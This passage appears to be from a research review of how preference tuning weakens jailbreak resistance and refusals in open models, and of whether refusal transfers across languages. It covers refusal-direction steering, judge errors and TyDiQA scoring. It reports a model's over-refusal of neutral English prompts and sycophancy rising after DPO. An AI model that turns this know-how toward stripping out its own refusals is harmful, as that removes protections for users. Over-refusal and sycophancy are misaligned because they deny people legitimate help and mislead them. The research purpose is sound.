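Geng and colleagues suspect that the Tülu 3 prompts, which all four datasets use, seldom produce pairs with a useful difference in safety. They also suspect that the worst result is due to the two models behind it, because Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B.

Their own table has the data to check the second conjecture on all three cheaper datasets. Each cell below gives the chosen model's score minus the rejected model's, followed by the change in the tuned model's score.

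| Chosen over rejected | DAN | JailbreakTrigger | WildJailbreakTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | −28.7, −25.4 | −14.2, −13.0 | +2.4, −7.8 | −13.5, −15.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | +13.0, −3.0 | −2.8, −1.2 | +2.7, +1.4 | +4.3, −0.9 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | +8.0, −14.7 | +3.5, −8.0 | +6.6, −1.5 | +6.1, −8.1 |

The safety gap between the chosen and rejected models closely predicts the worst average result. Qwen 3B was 13.5 points easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B on average, and the tuned model lost 15.4 points of resistance. But the gap predicts the wrong direction for the other two averages. Across the nine individual comparisons, the tuned model lost resistance in all three where the chosen model was less safe, and in five of the six where it was safer. The Llama pairs are the hardest to explain, because the tuned model lost resistance on every test even though the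 chosen model was safer on all of them.

The conjecture may depend on the gap on the training prompts, which these scores do not measure. WildJailbreakTest is the closest available substitute, because the Tülu 3 prompts include some from its sister collection. On that test, the chosen model was slightly safer in all three cases, yet two of the three tuned models became less safe.

The general ability scores fit the results better. Datasets that improved general ability more also reduced jailbreak resistance more, with gains of 6.2, 5.8, 3.9 and 2.1 points accompanied by losses of 15.4, 11.0, 8.1 and 0.9. If the two were unrelated, the rankings of four runs would match exactly one time in 24. The pessimistic view predicts this pattern, since a model that has learned more about being helpful would also be more helpful to someone with a jailbreak. The pattern could equally mean that some datasets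 changed the model more than others. Most likely, something common to all four runs lowers resistance, and a less safe chosen model makes the loss worse.

### The safety prompts in the Tülu 3 data

The four runs share their prompts as well as their starting model, and some of those prompts are about safety. Lambert and colleagues list three safety collections among their sources for DPO. CoCoNot contains requests that a model should decline, some only because they are unanswerable. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix contain harmful and harmless requests, both plain and adversarial. The three collections supply 63,695 of the 425,145 prompts listed, or 15%.

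Safety pairs probably make up a smaller share of the 8-billion-parameter model's data. That mix has no separate safety component, so its safety prompts must come mainly from the 116,355 pairs that reuse prompts from SFT. About 12% of the SFT prompts come from the three safety collections. If the reused prompts are a representative sample, the mix contains nearly 14,000 safety pairs, about 5% of the total.

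The Tülu 3 pairs therefore did train safety-related behaviour, and they may even have trained the model to be less safe. GPT-4o rated the answers on the four qualities used in UltraFeedback, which do not include harmlessness. When one answer to a harmful prompt refuses and the other complies, the one that complies could easily score higher on helpfulness and instruction-following. In the datasets built without a judge, the larger model's answer was always preferred, whether or not it refused. Even when both answers refuse, DPO can reduce refusals through likelihood displacement.

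This weakens Tülu 3 as evidence for the pessimistic view. Its loss of jailbreak resistance may be a side effect of learning from everyday requests, or a direct effect of several thousand pairs in which GPT-4o rated the wrong answer higher. The dataset is public, so anyone could count how often GPT-4o rated compliance above refusal on the harmful prompts. A high count would favour the explanation that these pairs directly caused the loss.

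### Safety after each stage

The origin of the starting model's safety is much clearer. When Lambert and colleagues left the safety collections out of SFT, the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score was 74.7 instead of 93.1, while most of its other scores stayed about the same. The safety data in SFT therefore added more than 18 points to the safety score before preference tuning began.

Lambert and colleagues also published scores for each later stage, ending with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In the table, the refusal and jailbreak rows are averages over the same groups of three tests as before.

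| Tülu 3 model | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Refusal | 96.0 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| | Jailbreak resistance | 90.3 | 79.3 | 75.4 |
| 70 billion | Refusal | 96.3 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| | Jailbreak resistance | 92.5 | 80.8 | 80.2 |
| 405 billion | All six tests | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

Jailbreak resistance fell slightly more during DPO at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, so greater size gave no protection in that range. The 70-billion-parameter model's DAN score fell from 93.7 to 69.0, while its XSTest score rose from 91.1 to 94.9. At 405 billion parameters, the overall score fell by only 2.2 points, though it started lower. That model is larger than nearly all others in this literature, and a single run is not enough to show that the effect shrinks with size.

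A newer family of open models shows a similar sequence. *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute's report on its successor models, presents preference tuning mainly as a way to improve capabilities. The models' DPO stage builds on delta learning. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter models gave unsafe answers at each training stage. They used prompts from SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, another collection of hazardous prompts, with a Claude model as the judge. One branch, Instruct, answers directly, and the other, Think, writes out its reasoning first.

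| Unsafe answers | Base | After SFT | After DPO and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Instruct, AILuminate | 35.4% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Think, SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| Think, AILuminate | 35.4% | 13.8% | 15.3% |

SFT again accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the base model. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. On AILuminate, the Instruct model still ended with twice as many unsafe answers as it had after SFT. These prompts are not jailbreaks, which suggests that preference tuning can weaken even ordinary refusals.

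The same model family also provides evidence that the pairs matter. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data consists of 125,000 delta learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 longer conversations. The study found that the rate of sycophantic agreement, a tendency to side with the user, more than doubled during DPO. When the researchers trained the same SFT model separately on each of the two larger groups, the delta learning pairs led to more sycophancy than the judged pairs. Because both runs started from the same model, the difference must come from the data, though refusal may respond differently from sycophancy.

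Latif and colleagues found a much wider spread in unsafe answer rates among models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base, with no SFT. On SORRY-Bench, the rates ranged from 10.3% after training on instruction following to 55.7% after training on general tasks, compared with 39.0% for the base. This suggests that the choice of data matters more when the starting model has had no safety training, although these runs did not use preference pairs.

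### An experiment that would separate the causes

A direct test would remove every preference pair that concerns safety, then train several starting models on the remaining pairs. Lu and colleagues came closest with their 1-billion-parameter OLMo models. Before SFT, one copy's training had ended with web text and the other's with safety text. After SFT, the two copies scored within about a point of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following. Besides running DPO on UltraFeedback, Lu and colleagues trained both copies on about 20,000 Chatbot Arena votes. The table shows how many points of refusal each copy lost.

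| Starting model | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Web text last | 32.2 | 9.1 |
| Safety text last | 24.0 | 6.8 |

With either set of pairs, the copy given safety text lost about a quarter less safety. Two starting models can therefore seem equally safe but later lose different amounts of safety. The order of the text also mattered when Lu and colleagues gave a model both safety text and filtered web text. The model lost about 21 points on average if the safety text came last and 36 if the safety text came first.

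The difference between the columns is harder to interpret. Arena votes did the most damage in the 14-dataset comparison, but here they reduced refusals less than UltraFeedback did. The Arena runs had only about a third as many training steps, which may fully explain this. The advantage of the safety-text copy shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 in the version pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, so fully trained models may not show it.

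A fuller experiment could start with the two existing versions of Tülu-3-8B-SFT, one trained with safety data and one without. The version without it scored 74.7, which leaves room for improvement. Adding a third starting model from another family, such as OLMo-2-7B-SFT, would test whether the results are specific to Llama. Each model would go through three separate DPO runs, one on the full Tülu 3 pairs, one on the same pairs without safety prompts, and one on those filtered pairs with randomly assigned labels. The filter would also have to remove pairs in which either answer refuses an ordinary prompt, because they directly teach the model about refusing.

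Under the optimistic view, training on the filtered pairs should improve the less safe Tülu model. Under the pessimistic view, it should reduce jailbreak resistance in all three models, and under the data-centred view, it should change little in any of them. Comparing results from the full and filtered pairs would isolate the effect of the safety prompts, and training on random labels would show how much damage comes from further training without a consistent preference. Researchers would need to report plain refusal, jailbreak resistance and over-refusal separately.

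The experiment would need a modest amount of compute. Lambert and colleagues' DPO run at this size took ten hours on eight H100 graphics processors. Training three starting models on each of three sets of pairs, with three repetitions, would therefore take about eleven days on the same hardware.

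## Does refusal learned in one language work in others?

Tülu 3's safety tests used English prompts, as most safety tests do. A person who writes to a model in Slovenian or Yoruba benefits from its safety training only if that training also works in those languages.

Studies of this question often use "safety" for different behaviours, and a model can do well on one but badly on another. Some studies measure toxic continuations, and others measure refusals of plain harmful requests. To refuse for the right reason, a model must also recognise that the request is harmful, which is hardest in low-resource languages. A model may recognise the harm and still comply, or it may misunderstand the request and reply with something useless but harmless.

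### Toxic continuations in 17 languages

The clearest evidence that English preference pairs can change behaviour in other languages concerns toxicity. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) ran DPO on six pretrained models with 24,576 English pairs. Each pair contains two continuations of the same opening, and the chosen one is not toxic. The researchers then gave the models about 1,000 openings in each of 17 languages. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per opening, and an automatic classifier scored them for toxicity.

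The table shows the share of openings that drew at least one toxic continuation, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO on English pairs |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

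The larger models improved less, but this may have little to do with size. Li and colleagues trained all the parameters of the two smallest models but less than 2% of the parameters of the others.

The tuned models wrote somewhat less fluently. Other abilities seem to have survived in the larger BLOOM model, the only one tested for this. Its scores on three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese all changed by no more than 0.7 points.

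Li and colleagues trace the effect in mGPT to a small group of neurons. Part of each layer in a language model computes

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_j a_j(x)\,v_j,\qquad a_j(x)=g\big(\langle u_j,x\rangle\big)$$

where $x$ is the model's internal state at the current token and $g$ is a fixed function. Neuron $j$ becomes active when $x$ matches its pattern $u_j$. It then adds the vector $v_j$ to the state, which makes certain words more likely to come next. To find the neurons behind toxic text, they trained a simple classifier to detect toxic English comments from mGPT's activations, and picked the 100 vectors $v_j$ that pointed most nearly in the classifier's direction. Of the corresponding neurons, 36 were active after toxic English openings, out of 196,608 in the whole model.

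Some of these neurons promote words with related meanings in several languages. One of them makes "propaganda" more likely in both English and Russian. When Li and colleagues lowered the activity of all 36 by hand, without training, the average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO on English pairs also made these neurons less active in every language. The English pairs therefore seem to have worked in Korean because toxic Korean text depends on some of the same neurons.

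If this account is right, transfer should be strongest for languages that the model represents much as it represents English. Li and colleagues tested this with sentence retrieval. They took 200 toxic prompts that exist in every language and checked how often the internal representation of, say, a Spanish prompt was closest to that of its English counterpart. Retrieval accuracy correlated with the fall in toxicity at $r=0.73$, accounting for about half of the variation between languages. Toxicity fell most in Spanish, Dutch and other close relatives of English, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. The study includes no low-resource languages, because the toxicity classifier doesn't cover them.

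This experiment used only safety pairs, so it shows what safety training can transfer to other languages, but not what models learn from general instruction data. Li and colleagues mention a benchmark on which Llama 2 models tuned on broad preference collections were less toxic in many languages. One of those collections was HH-RLHF, which includes harmlessness pairs, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of general instruction data either.

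### A shared direction for refusal

The toxicity study used pretrained models that had never learned to refuse. Research on refusal uses chat models and often starts from the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations that is linked to refusing.

Researchers calculate it as a difference between two averages. Let $x_{i,l}(t)$ be the model's activation vector at layer $l$ and token position $i$ when it processes prompt $t$. With a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of harmless ones, the direction is

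$$r_{i,l}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H}x_{i,l}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B}x_{i,l}(t)$$

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each prompt, and the subtraction removes what harmful and harmless prompts share. Each layer and position gives a candidate direction, and researchers keep the one with the strongest effect on refusal.

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts per language, in English and in machine translations into 13 other languages. They first measured how often three chat models complied with 572 other harmful prompts.

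| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Despite these gaps, the direction calculated from English prompts affected refusal in every language. Adding it to Gemma's activations lowered compliance to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Directions calculated from German and Thai prompts worked about as well, and the directions for different languages were nearly parallel. Wang and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction is universal among safety-aligned languages, those in which the model already refuses reliably. They measured the effect only on harmful prompts, so the result doesn't show that adding the direction helps a model tell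 harmful requests from harmless ones.

They attribute the remaining gaps to how far apart the model keeps harmful and harmless prompts in each language. Suppose a model refuses when a prompt's activations reach 10 units along the refusal direction, and harmful prompts average 15 units in English but 9 in Thai. Many harmful Thai prompts then fall short of the threshold, even though the direction is the same in both languages.

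To measure the separation, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score, which for each prompt is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance from prompts of its own kind and $b$ its average distance from prompts of the other kind. A score near 1 means that harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. In Llama, the average was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.32 for German, Thai, Chinese and Yoruba.

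This fits English's advantage but not the differences among the other languages. Yoruba had the highest score of the four, although Llama complied with 83% of the harmful Yoruba prompts and under 4% of the German ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful Yoruba prompts form a tight cluster that is still too close to the harmless ones.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the procedure with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

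| Language | Compliance with harmful prompts | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

The silhouette scores follow compliance closely here. Adding the English direction lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

The language used to calculate the direction mattered even more. Ivanova scores a direction's influence on refusal from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible effect). On English prompts, the Belarusian direction scored 0.93, almost as high as the English direction, while the Bashkir direction scored 0.01. Ivanova concludes that directions transfer from languages in which the model is at least partly aligned, and that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any of the four languages.

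The second half of that conclusion is a little too strong. By the same measure, the published rates imply that the Tajik direction has an influence of about 0.3 on English and 0.6 on Belarusian, which suggests a gradual difference rather than a sharp one.

The method may also explain some of the failure. A model that refuses only 8% of harmful Tajik prompts provides few examples of refusal for calculating a direction. Ivanova took all the directions from layer 30, but the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction was most similar to it at layers 20 to 25. Directions from other layers might have transferred better.

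The evidence comes from one model and relies on machine translations. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three target languages, checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident in the Bashkir.

### English refusals in twelve European languages

Experiments on activations show what a model could do with an English refusal signal, but not what happens when a developer tunes a model to refuse in English and then tests it in other languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran that test in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, using a new dataset called RefusEU.

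RefusEU covers 12 European languages and 14 categories of harm, with over 4,000 preference pairs per language. Each pair has a harmful request as the prompt, a refusal as the chosen answer and a harmful reply as the rejected answer. Krasnodębska and colleagues started with versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Other developers had already disabled these models' refusals, so almost any caution after tuning would come from the new pairs. In the English-only condition, the researchers ran DPO on 2,889 English pairs. They then tested each model on 1,400 harmful requests in every language.

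The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful answer, so lower is safer.

| Language | 8B before | 8B after English pairs | 70B before | 70B after English pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7% | 0.9% | 81.1% | 0.1% |
| German | 26.2% | 1.7% | 49.8% | 1.4% |
| Italian | 64.3% | 2.9% | 66.7% | 3.7% |
| French | 49.7% | 4.3% | 55.1% | 0.4% |
| Spanish | 73.5% | 0.4% | 76.2% | 0.2% |
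| Portuguese | 70.2% | 0.4% | 74.2% | 1.4% |
| Polish | 79.0% | 2.0% | 88.9% | 2.1% |
| Czech | 58.8% | 2.4% | 70.1% | 3.2% |
| Slovak | 62.1% | 3.6% | 72.1% | 13.5% |
| Slovenian | 58.2% | 2.1% | 73.3% | 19.8% |
| Lithuanian | 41.9% | 3.4% | 50.4% | 8.2% |
| Latvian | 53.9% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 7.5% |
| **Average** | 59.4% | 2.5% | 67.9% | 5.1% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English safety training does not reliably transfer to other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Their best evidence is the 70-billion-parameter model, which almost never gave a harmful answer in English but did so for one Slovenian request in five. With 1,400 requests, the sampling error on the Slovenian figure is only about one percentage point. Meta's own 8-billion-parameter chat model similarly gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the English requests but about 34% of the Slovenian and Latvian ones.

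But the same table shows considerable transfer between languages. Training on English pairs eliminated nearly three-quarters of the larger model's harmful answers in Slovenian and almost all of those in Spanish. On the smaller model, English pairs led to slightly fewer harmful answers than a dataset balanced across all 12 languages (2.5% against 3.5%), which contradicts the paper's statement that balanced data gave the lowest rates for both models.

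The smaller model's good scores may come partly from switching to English. After English-only tuning, the share of its answers in the prompt's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The larger model nearly always answered in the user's language. A refusal in English still withholds the harmful help, but a model that switches to English hasn't necessarily learned to refuse in Slovenian. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that forcing the small model to answer in the user's language can make it less safe, which supports this explanation.

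They also tuned the smaller model on each of the other languages separately, and English was the best source. On average, the English-tuned model gave harmful answers to 2.7% of requests in the other 11 languages, compared with 3.7% for the model tuned on French, 16.0% for Lithuanian and 22.0% for Latvian. English pairs even protected Latvian better than pairs in Lithuanian, its closest relative in the set (6.2% harmful answers against 13.8%), although Krasnodębska and colleagues stress that related languages help each other. As in Ivanova's study, a language the model handles well seems to make a better source than one it handles badly.

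Two features of the design probably make transfer look easier than it would be in practice. The starting models had once been trained to refuse, so the English pairs may have revived an old ability instead of teaching a new one. Every chosen answer was also a refusal, so the models may have learned to refuse harmless requests too. The main test can't detect this because it contains only harmful requests.

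In this one study, avoiding toxic text carried over to other languages more evenly than refusing harmful requests did. On two multilingual toxicity benchmarks, the rate of toxic output fell from about 20% to below 5% in every training condition, including English-only training.

### Do the internal and behavioural findings conflict?

The finding that languages share a refusal direction is compatible with the finding that a model refuses in English but not in Slovenian, if a shared mechanism makes transfer possible without guaranteeing it.

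Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for neurons that contribute to refusals but matter little for ordinary answers, and then for links between such neurons in neighbouring layers. These links form what they call safety pathways, and the links found in both English and another language form a shared pathway. Languages that shared more links with English tended to be safer to begin with. Disrupting the shared links weakened refusals far more than disrupting the same number of random links, so the overlap seems to matter for refusal.

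Their analysis also explains why overlap isn't enough. Let $L_X$ be the model's loss on safe answers in another language $X$, so that a lower loss means better refusals. Let $g_X$ and $g_E$ be the gradients of the losses for $X$ and for English with respect to the shared parameters. A small training step of size $\eta$ on English examples alone changes the loss in the other language by approximately

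$$\Delta L_X\approx-\eta\,\langle g_X,g_E\rangle$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training in English also improves refusals in $X$. If they point in opposite directions, it makes refusals in $X$ worse. If they are at right angles, it has no effect on them, however many parameters the languages share. The formula assumes that each language's refusals depend mainly on its own pathway, and it holds only for small steps. Miao and colleagues found some agreement between English and every other language they checked, generally more for languages that were common in pretraining.

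They then trained models to imitate safe answers, updating only the parameters on the English pathway. This is SFT on safety data, included here for comparison. With English examples alone, Gemma-2-9B's average rate of unsafe answers on MultiJail fell from 12.3% to 3.9% across English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. When they trained on many languages but left one out, the unsafe rate in the omitted language fell from 10.2% to 1.9% for Korean, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% for Bengali. Gemma still refused fewer than 1% of harmless XSTest questions, so it had not started refusing everything.

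Small differences in these results may be noise, though. Miao and colleagues report the untuned Gemma model's unsafe rate on Bengali MultiJail prompts as 20.3% in one comparison and 13.0% in another.

Another possibility is that a model's recognition of harm is shared across languages more than its refusal is. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. Like Wang and colleagues, they subtracted the model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones, but they call the result a harm direction. For the refusal direction, they compared answers that refused with answers that complied.

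In the middle of the network, the harm directions for English and five Indian languages were almost parallel, with an average cosine of 0.90 (1 would mean identical directions). The refusal direction was nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer. The activity that produced a refusal came mostly in the last layers, which were also much more language-specific. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, or experts. In the middle of the network, five to seven of the ten experts most closely linked to harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language, but in the last layer at most two were.

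This suggests that Wang and colleagues' universal direction may largely be a signal that a request is harmful, which later parts of the model turn into a refusal more reliably in some languages than in others. Strengthening this signal while Sarvam wrote its answers made it refuse in 65% of the cases where it had complied with a harmful request in an Indian language, and in only 4% of harmless cases. Before it was strengthened, the signal was also stronger in English.

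Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the safety gap between languages is not a failure to detect harm. Their evidence supports this for languages Sarvam was built to handle. But in Ivanova's model, harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts were barely distinguishable, so for the least-supported languages the problem may start with a failure to recognize harm.

Refusals can also depend more on English wording than on meaning. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) provides rare evidence of this from a large commercial model. GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about demographic groups in English and none of them in Swahili. The English refusals were mistakes, so the model behaved better in Swahili here. But a model that reacts to particular English words is also likely to miss some harmful requests in Swahili.

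Models do not always become more permissive outside English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) tested two models in 11 other languages. Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests, but Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones.

### Measuring refusal outside English

Some of the apparent differences between languages come from the tests. Most multilingual safety tests translate English prompts, and the translating model may refuse a harmful prompt or soften it. Al Sahili and colleagues found that 1.2% of the translations they audited were still in English, even though they had passed automatic format checks. These prompts test refusal in English, but the results are counted under another language. In a joint exercise on two open models and ten languages, government institutes from several countries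 found that literal translation was not enough. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that even leaving English names in a translated prompt creates a mixed-language input that tests safety less well.

The judge that labels the answers can introduce a larger error. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two automatic safety judges with human labels on 50 MultiJail prompts per language.

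| Language | Qwen Guard | Gemma Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 100% | 88% |
| Bengali | 86% | 80% |
| Telugu | 86% | 76% |
| Swahili | 70% | 64% |

Samples of 50 are small, and the human labelers read the answers in Korean translation. Still, a judge that is right only 70% of the time could seriously distort a transfer test. If $p$ is the true share of unsafe answers, and the judge is right 70% of the time on safe and unsafe answers alike, the measured share is

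$$0.7\,p+0.3\,(1-p)=0.3+0.4\,p$$

A model that gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts in both Korean and Swahili would then have a measured unsafe rate of 10% in Korean, assuming the judge is perfect in that language, and 34% in Swahili. If tuning raised the true Swahili rate by 20 points, the measured rate would rise by only 8. Judge errors can therefore create a false gap between languages and hide most of a real change within one of them.

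Judges do much better in some studies. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), the judge's agreement with native speakers had a kappa of 0.85 to 0.91 for most of the Indian languages (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). For Telugu it was only 0.56, but four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.64 for GPT-4o across South Asian languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that judges usually matched human labels of compliance and refusal more than 85% of the time, but did notably worse in Igbo.

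A judge model's accuracy in English is a poor guide to its accuracy in other languages. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, found that judges trained on English to rate general answer quality had a correlation of 0.84 with reference scores in English, 0.66 in Spanish and 0.64 in Basque. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes work that used a judge for Arabic after validating the method only in English. The choice of judge can also change the result. *AfriGuard* (2026) measured higher refusal rates in African languages with its own judge than with a baseline judge, possibly because its judge could process more of each answer.

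Refusals vary by language. Vij and colleagues observed that models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi. In some other languages, including Malay and Swahili, answers sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. A judge that relies on typical refusal phrases could misclassify both kinds of answer.

They also saw more gibberish and invented content in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. Studies that count harmful answers, such as MultiJail and RefusEU, treat gibberish as safe. Studies that count every answer other than a refusal as compliance, such as those by Wang and colleagues and by Ivanova, may treat it as unsafe. The two scores can differ considerably. For example, Ivanova's model complied with about 24% of the harmful Belarusian prompts but gave harmful answers to only 16%.

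Several of the newer studies avoid the problem by labelling unusable answers separately. How much this matters depends on the model. In *Minionese*, a safety benchmark in 18 languages, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) excluded incoherent answers but found almost none from the three models. But their filter checks language, character encoding and length, so a fluent answer to the wrong question would pass.

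Preference tuning can change the share of unusable answers, and the rate of harmful answers may then improve while the refusal rate gets worse, or the reverse. Suppose a model answers 100 harmful Swahili prompts with 40 harmful answers, 50 refusals and 10 pieces of nonsense. After tuning, it gives 25 harmful answers, 40 refusals and 35 pieces of nonsense. Its rate of harmful answers has improved by 15 points, but its refusal rate has dropped by 10.

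## Do lower language scores mean lost ability?

A lower score on a language benchmark after tuning does not necessarily mean the model has lost ability in that language. The model may have lost words or facts, but it may also have understood the question and replied in English, or replied in the right language at greater length than the scoring rule is designed for. Nonsense answers to Swahili prompts, for example, would be stronger evidence that tuning had damaged the model's Swahili.

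### Tülu 2 on TyDiQA

The Allen Institute's Tülu 2 models are the clearest case of a language score falling during preference tuning on mostly English data. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 models of three sizes with SFT on about 326,000 examples, then with DPO on UltraFeedback. They tested each model on the version of TyDiQA that supplies a passage with each question, and included one worked example to show the format. The last column below shows how much DPO lengthened the models' answers to AlpacaEval, a separate set of open-ended English prompts.

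| Parameters | Llama 2 base | After SFT | After DPO | Change during DPO | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 51.2 | 46.4 | 44.5 | −1.9 | 15% |
| 13 billion | 56.5 | 53.2 | 39.7 | −13.5 | 37% |
| 70 billion | 62.6 | 53.6 | 35.8 | −17.8 | 40% |

Language scores fell more in the larger models, whereas in most safety experiments the smallest models changed the most. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, changed by at most half a point at every size.

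Ivison and colleagues blame the lower TyDiQA scores on the mostly English training data. Neither training stage deliberately included other languages, so they think DPO probably pushed answers in those languages further from the model's training data. They suggest adding multilingual data to both stages, but they did not try it. They report the longer answers separately and do not connect them with the TyDiQA result.

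The longer answers and the TyDiQA losses may well be connected. Answer length grew least at 7 billion parameters and most at 70 billion, the same order as the losses. Three sizes would match in order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 51.2 on TyDiQA, the same as the smallest pretrained Llama 2. It is hard to believe that the two models were equally good at reading Arabic and Korean. A pretrained model copies the format of the worked example, while a chat model tends to write a sentence, which may lower its score.

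### How a correct answer loses points

The TyDiQA score here is token F1, which compares the words of an answer with those of a short reference answer. Suppose the answer has $n_a$ words, the reference has $n_r$, and they share $s$. Precision is $s/n_a$, recall is $s/n_r$, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2s}{n_a+n_r}$$

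Every extra word increases $n_a$ and lowers the score, even if it is true.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) reproduces an Indonesian question from TyDiQA that asks where the Councils of Carthage took place. The reference answer is "kota Kartago di Afrika" (the city of Carthage in Africa). The other answers in this table are invented.

| Answer | Words | Shared with reference | F1 |
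|---|---|---|---|
| kota Kartago di Afrika | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Konsili Kartago diadakan di kota Kartago di Afrika (the same answer as a full sentence) | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| The full sentence, followed by "selama abad ke-3, ke-4, dan ke-5" (during the 3rd, 4th and 5th centuries) | 14 | 4 | 0.44 |
| kota Kairo di Afrika (the city of Cairo in Africa, which is wrong) | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| the city of Carthage in Africa | 6 | 0 | 0.00 |

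The wrong answer beats both of the correct sentences, and the correct answer in English gets nothing.

Doubling the length of an exactly matching answer lowers its score by a third, which is also how much the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model's score fell. If its earlier score came entirely from exact matches, the model could have remained just as accurate while using twice as many words. Ivison and colleagues give one TyDiQA score per model, with no answer lengths and no breakdown by language, so their figures cannot confirm or rule this out. Neither their explanation nor this one has been tested directly on the models whose scores fell most.

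*TyDi QA* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark, estimates that people score 82 to 95 F1 out of 100 in seven of its languages. *MLQA* (2019), which introduced a similar benchmark, reports that 49% of one system's errors partly overlapped with the reference answer and another 7% were acceptable answers with no overlap. That system could only copy text from the passage, whereas a chat model that writes its own sentences has many more ways to answer correctly and still lose points.

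### Was it preference tuning or SFT?

Ryan and colleagues tested four 7-billion-parameter chat models, including Tülu 2, on TyDiQA in nine languages and compared each with its pretrained base.

| Model | Base | SFT data | Preference tuning | TyDiQA, compared with the base | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | Llama 2 | 13.1% non-English | DPO on UltraFeedback | Better in most languages | 8.2% worse |
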